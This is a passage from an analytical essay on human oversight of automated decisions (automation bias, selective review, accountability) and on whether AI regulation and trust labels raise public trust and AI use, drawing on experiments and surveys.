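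A team can fall short of that standard and still do better than a person working alone. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the hospital does better with the team than with the doctor alone. If only accuracy mattered, it would do better still by letting the AI decide alone. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a product look safe. They want anyone who says a human is in the loop to show what effect that person has.

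If the doctor who is right 70% of the time replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%. To improve on the AI, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. Her task is also harder than reversing a yes-or-no answer, because after rejecting a wrong diagnosis she still has to find the right one.

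A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still have information it lacks. She can examine the patient, and she may notice that somebody entered the wrong age or mixed up two blood samples. Checking can also be easier than diagnosing, for example when the AI flags a test result she had overlooked and can confirm. These are good reasons to have her check the facts the AI used, but weaker reasons to let her overrule its conclusion because she disagrees.

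### Oversight designed to work

Defenders of oversight can reply that most of these studies tested people in badly designed jobs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

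If software that looks for bleeding in head scans breaks down, a radiologist can read the scans herself. This handover will save lives even if she could never improve on the software's results while it works. Vaccaro's meta-analysis shows that synergy is rare in decisions, but that doesn't mean handovers fail. However, the radiologist has to keep reading some scans without the software, or she may lose the ability to take over.

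Human review works better when reviewers choose carefully which decisions to check. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Half of those errors are among the 200 cases where the system was least certain. If a reviewer catches half of the errors she sees and overturns 5% of the correct decisions, reviewing everything would increase the total from 100 errors to 545. Reviewing only the 200 uncertain cases would correct 25 errors and add seven or eight, leaving about 82.

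In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers didn't measure whether those methods caught more errors, but their findings give employers reason to expect that an overseer who has to check everything will lose interest.

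Selective checking, where people review only the decisions a system is uncertain about, can miss errors the system makes with high confidence. A model that penalises a postcode, for example, may confidently give low scores to applicants who live there. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions, and someone has to compare the totals for each group.

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues identified a range of outputs that often misled clinicians, and estimated that withholding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, studied a similar method, in which a second model decides which predictions to withhold. They were concerned that a tool may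 be less accurate for some groups of patients and that clinicians may rely on it anyway. Withholding a prediction prevents clinicians from relying on it, but also leaves them without help, perhaps in the cases where they most need it. The second model can also miss a bad prediction.

A simpler change is to have people record their own decision before they see the AI's. Green considers this promising because some experiments found that it improved results. It takes extra time, so a hospital could use it only for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

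Explanations have been less effective at helping people catch AI errors. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations to the predictions brought accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists a dozen flawed assumptions, including that explanations improve oversight, that people and machines always work better together, that overseers know what to do, and that they will have the right intentions. It also recommends that systems explain their decisions. This is consistent with the list if reviewers need explanations but also need the time, knowledge and authority to act on them.

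Besides better working conditions and training, the Supervisor recommends audits, checks on samples of decisions, and feedback from the people affected. Feedback would address the Italian and German professionals' complaint that they never found out whether they had chosen well. An agency could also mix old cases with known answers into its reviewers' daily work, to see whether reviewers catch fewer errors as they get used to the system. It would have to make sure the test cases didn't affect anyone's benefits.

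### Answering for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that a person should approve each decision. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, said in May 2026 that keeping overall accountability is more important.

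Making a senior manager answer for all of a bank's lending fits the evidence well. That manager can see the error rates and the gaps between groups, and can replace or suspend the model, while a clerk who approves one refusal at a time can do none of this. This arrangement also addresses Green's objection that oversight policies make junior staff take the blame for their superiors' choices.

But managers can be accountable for a system's overall error rate without helping the people it still judges wrongly. If a bank reduces its wrongful refusals from 2% to 1%, its managers deserve credit, but each applicant it still wrongly refuses needs someone who can correct her record. The arguments for hearing her based on dignity and accountability also hold even where a reviewer wouldn't make decisions more accurate on average. Accountability for overall results can therefore replace routine human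 approval more easily than it can replace appeals.

A bank that receives a million loan applications a year could review fewer of them more carefully without hiring anyone. Its ten loan officers now sign off on every file and have a little over a minute for each. They could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 240 files a day. They might take 140 from applicants who asked for a review, 50 from the cases where the model was least certain, and 50 at random.

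Under the GDPR, the bank would have to meet the conditions for automated decisions, including a human review for anyone who asks. If more than 140 people a day asked, it would need to hire more officers or do fewer of the other checks. Before switching, it could test both arrangements on old files, as Green would require of a public agency. The test would show which one catches more false records and misread incomes, but not how many of the refused applicants would have repaid their loans.

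## Does regulation create trust, and does trust create use?

If the bank's loan officers checked fewer files but checked each one properly, the bank could no longer tell every applicant that a member of staff had approved the decision. Some applicants might then trust the bank less, even though it would be treating them better. Laux warned of the opposite problem, where people trust a safeguard that is weak.

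The European Commission expects safeguards to make people trust AI, and that trust to lead them to use it. Its 2020 White Paper called trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI. But a label could improve people's opinion of a system without leading them to use it, and people can use a system every day without trusting it.

### Experiments with overseers and labels

For research on oversight, Laux cites Aoki's *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), an online experiment in Japan about care plans for older people. Participants trusted plans made with AI more when they read that a human was still involved. Aoki randomly assigned who read this, so the message probably caused the difference. But the experiment measured what participants said about a plan on a screen, and they could not tell whether the human did anything useful.

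Other researchers have tested certificates. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate AI in situations such as hiring or choosing music, before and after seeing a label. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany how much of an imaginary €100,000 inheritance they would hand to an investment adviser. One group got a human adviser. The other three got an automated one, either with no information about its quality, with certification from TÜV (a German inspection company known for checking cars), or with a mathematical proof that it followed customers' wishes.

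The newest experiments are from 2026. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on fictional systems. The largest had 846 participants, nearly all living in Britain. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light grades for trustworthiness.

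| Study | Result | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski | Stated trust rose by 9 points out of 100 for high-stakes uses and by 7 for low-stakes ones | Weakly: the same people answered twice, with no comparison group |
| Tausch and colleagues | The certificate and the proof made no significant difference to trust or to the sum invested | Yes, but the money was imaginary |
| De Almeida and colleagues, largest experiment | A label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.8 points and intention to use it by 0.6, on seven-point scales | Yes, for stated trust and intentions |
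| Pfeuffer | Better grades raised trust, intention to use and the price people would pay | Yes, for ratings of imaginary products |

Scharowski's figures are probably too high, because participants rated a system, saw a label and then rated the system again, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The German result may be too low, because Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a disclaimer that few companies would include with a seal.

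Their study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Participants gave the uncertified automated adviser €51,700 on average and the certified one €54,500. Individual sums varied so widely that the certificate's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a €5,000 decrease to a €10,000 increase. The human adviser received €59,700, significantly more than the automated advisers received on average.

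Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among those who trusted the issuer. Researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, so those who trusted the issuer may differ in other ways that explain the result. If trust in the issuer does make the difference, an official seal will raise trust least among people who already distrust officials.

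### What happens to systems without a label

A label on one system can make people less willing to use another. In their largest experiment, de Almeida and colleagues showed everyone a second system without a label. People who had first seen a labelled system were 0.29 points less inclined to use the second one than people who had seen no label.

Labels might therefore not increase use overall. If 25 of the 100 systems in a market carried the label, a gain of 0.64 points for each of those and a loss of 0.29 for each of the other 75 would lower the average intention to use AI. The average would rise only if at least 32 of the 100 had the label. This calculation is rough, because the experiment involved two systems and people were told outright that the second had no certificate, whereas a real product would just have no label.

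Pfeuffer found that people rated products without a label about as highly as those with a middle grade. A company whose product deserves the lowest grade may therefore gain by staying out of a voluntary scheme. Compulsory grades would lower trust in that product and raise trust in the best ones. This is what O'Neill means by well-placed trust, whether or not total use grows.

### A label on a bad system

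OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study of 644 people that looked at what happens when a certified system fails. Participants used an AI to identify bacterial infestation. Beforehand, they trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant towards it (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used the system, its reliability mattered most. When it performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and the disappointment lowered their trust.

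The certificate also helped people using an unreliable system by making them more likely to follow its correct advice. Participants were protected from a bad certified system because they saw its mistakes. But a mortgage applicant sees a single decision and usually can't tell whether it was right, so a misleading certificate could keep her trust for years.

A user may also misread a label. The label that Scharowski tested covered security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users. In interviews with 12 people, 11 understood security as the label defined it, but only two understood fair user interaction that way. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures would encourage "blind trust". Tausch and colleagues describe the same problem in early online shopping, where customers took a seal for secure business practices as a sign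 of good products.

Companies have cheaper ways to win trust than passing an audit. Gulati (2026), in *Earned, Not Manufactured*, argues that people often trust chatbots because of humanlike cues and design choices, whether or not the chatbots meet any standard of transparency or oversight. Giving a bad chatbot a friendlier tone might therefore increase trust in it as much as certifying it would.

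All these experiments vary only what people read about a system, but a law can change the system itself. If people judge a system by its reliability once they have used it, rules that make AI more reliable could earn trust over several years, even among people who never notice a label. This is the most promising version of the Commission's claim, and experiments with labels can't test it.

### Wanting rules and trusting AI

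Polls show that people want AI regulated. In Britain, 89% consider independent regulation important and 51% do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. But people can want regulation because they expect AI to cause harm, and still expect harm after the rules are in place. Such figures therefore do not prove that rules would create trust, although politicians sometimes treat them as proof.

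*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 people in the United States. The Sentience Institute reports that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those who trusted AI companies and their technology more were less likely to. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show which attitude came first.

International surveys also suggest that trust in a regulator doesn't necessarily carry over to the technology. People around the world trust the EU more than the United States or China to regulate AI, according to *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, a dev.ua news report on Stanford University's AI Index. If that trust extended to AI itself, Europeans should be among the people who trust AI most. In the largest global survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*,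 Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In advanced economies, which include most of the EU, 39% were willing to trust AI, compared with 57% in emerging economies, many of which have no AI law.

### Better choices without more use

To find out whether trust leads to use, researchers have to watch what people do. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market with good and bad AI systems. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or delegate it to one of ten systems. Some participants learned nothing about the systems' quality. Others saw each system's accuracy, and one group also saw the quality of each system's data.

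People who saw the accuracy figures avoided bad systems much more often, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad systems. But they did not delegate more often than people who saw none. Even those with full information gave only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

Disclosure therefore led people to use better AI but did not lead them to use AI more. The experiment measured choices and can show cause and effect, but its market was artificial and the information in it was always true. Something other than missing information kept people from delegating, and Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

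People do seem more willing to use an algorithm when they expect a better result. AIhub reports a study in which more than 1,000 participants chose between a person and an algorithm for decisions about online dating and shares. Many more chose the algorithm when they were told it was more likely to succeed. Gabi Schaap, one of the researchers, thinks this shows that people weigh benefits and drawbacks rather than simply fearing algorithms. But a higher chance of success is also a reason to trust the algorithm, so the study can't show whether participants chose it because they trusted it or because it was useful.

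Other studies find that trust and use are correlated. In the German experiment, differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. But the certificate had not changed anyone's trust. Some participants had more trust to begin with, and they may also have been keener on investing.

### Worried people who use AI anyway

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Over the same period, AI did not become well liked. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five American surveys in November 2026 and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them.

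The Melbourne and KPMG survey is more useful here because it measured both trust and use in the same people. Of the respondents, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% of respondents, or three in ten regular users, used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, trust fell and worry grew while use increased.

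The Commission's claim that trust is a "prerequisite" for using AI is therefore wrong about consumers. Hundreds of millions of people began using AI before they trusted it and before the main European rules applied, so distrust can't have been the main barrier to use.

Distrust may still have slowed people's use of AI, but nobody knows how many more would use it if they trusted it more. The usage figures also count someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as someone who lets an AI manage her savings. People who say AI is developing too fast are judging an industry, and they may still like the chatbot on their phones. Trust varies with the system, the person and the context, as *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* explains, so a single percentage leaves out these differences.

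In the survey, people in emerging economies both trusted AI more and used it more, which supports the Commission's view. But their populations are younger on average, and a chatbot is more useful to someone who can't easily see a doctor or afford a tutor. Either difference could raise both trust and use.

### People who don't choose the system

A person who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but a benefit claimant who distrusts an agency's system can't take her claim to another agency. De Almeida and colleagues asked participants to imagine applying for a job through a hiring system and say whether they would use systems like it. In real life the employer decides whether to use one, and an applicant can only apply elsewhere.

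In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital that has to oversee a system called DocBot, partly to win the trust of patients, managers and the wider public. Only the managers decide whether to buy it, and they may buy it to save time or reject it for fear of a lawsuit, regardless of what patients think.

Public distrust can still end a system that people did not choose to use. In August 2020, after the British government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator set grades with a statistical model. The model lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested in the streets, and ministers abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. The number of users doesn't measure trust in systems like this, so appeals, protests, court cases and unclaimed benefits would be better evidence.

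### Why organisations hold back

Businesses that don't use AI rarely give public distrust as the main reason. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms in 2023 what made it hard to adopt AI, 39% cited difficulty finding a use for it, 21% cost and 16% a lack of expertise. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that US firms without AI most often said it didn't apply to their business, a problem that certifying the software wouldn't solve.

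Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms that have considered AI but not adopted it why they haven't. Lack of expertise is the most common answer, but many also mention unclear legal consequences and worries about data protection. Regulation could reduce the legal uncertainty, as the Commission hoped, or add to it, depending on how good the rules are.

These surveys can undercount firms that avoid AI because their customers would object. Such a firm may tick "no use for it", particularly if the form doesn't mention customers. Eurostat's question also leaves out firms that dismissed AI from the start.

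The EU's AI Act can't explain why AI use differs between member countries, because the same law applies in all of them. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 5% in Romania, according to Eurostat. Danish firms have more digital skills and more money to invest. Danes also trust their institutions more than Romanians do, so trust may be part of the explanation, but comparing two countries in one year can't separate its effect from those of skills and money.

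### A comparison that could settle it

The AI Act will soon provide a better test. From December 2027 its high-risk rules will cover software that scores borrowers but not software that mainly detects fraud. Many lenders use both. Britain has no equivalent law, so researchers could compare the two kinds of software there and in the EU, before and after the rules begin:

effect of the rules = (change in EU credit scoring − change in EU fraud detection) − (change in British credit scoring − change in British fraud detection)

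Suppose the share of EU lenders using AI rose by 12 percentage points for credit scoring and 10 for fraud detection, while the British shares rose by 10 and 11. The difference between the two uses would be two points in the EU and minus one in Britain, so the rules would have added three points to the share of EU lenders using AI for credit scoring. Subtracting fraud detection removes the effect of anything that makes EU lenders more willing to use AI in general. Subtracting the British difference removes the effect of improvements in credit scoring that reach every country.

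Those three points might come from clearer law rather than trust. The researchers would therefore have to ask borrowers in both places, at the same times, how much they trust each kind of software. If lenders' use rose but borrowers' trust didn't, the rules would have increased use in some way other than by raising trust.

To isolate the effect of trust on use, a loan comparison website could truthfully tell a random half of its visitors that a lender's model had passed its conformity assessment, and record who applied. Borrowers choose their lender, and the experiment would count applications instead of opinions. It would need lenders whose models differ in quality, to show whether the message also leads more people to apply to lenders with bad models.

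Researchers would have to start measuring well before December 2027, because the exemption for systems already on the market gives lenders a reason to adopt scoring models early. If researchers began their survey that December, they would miss these early purchases and might conclude that the law had discouraged lenders who had already bought their software.
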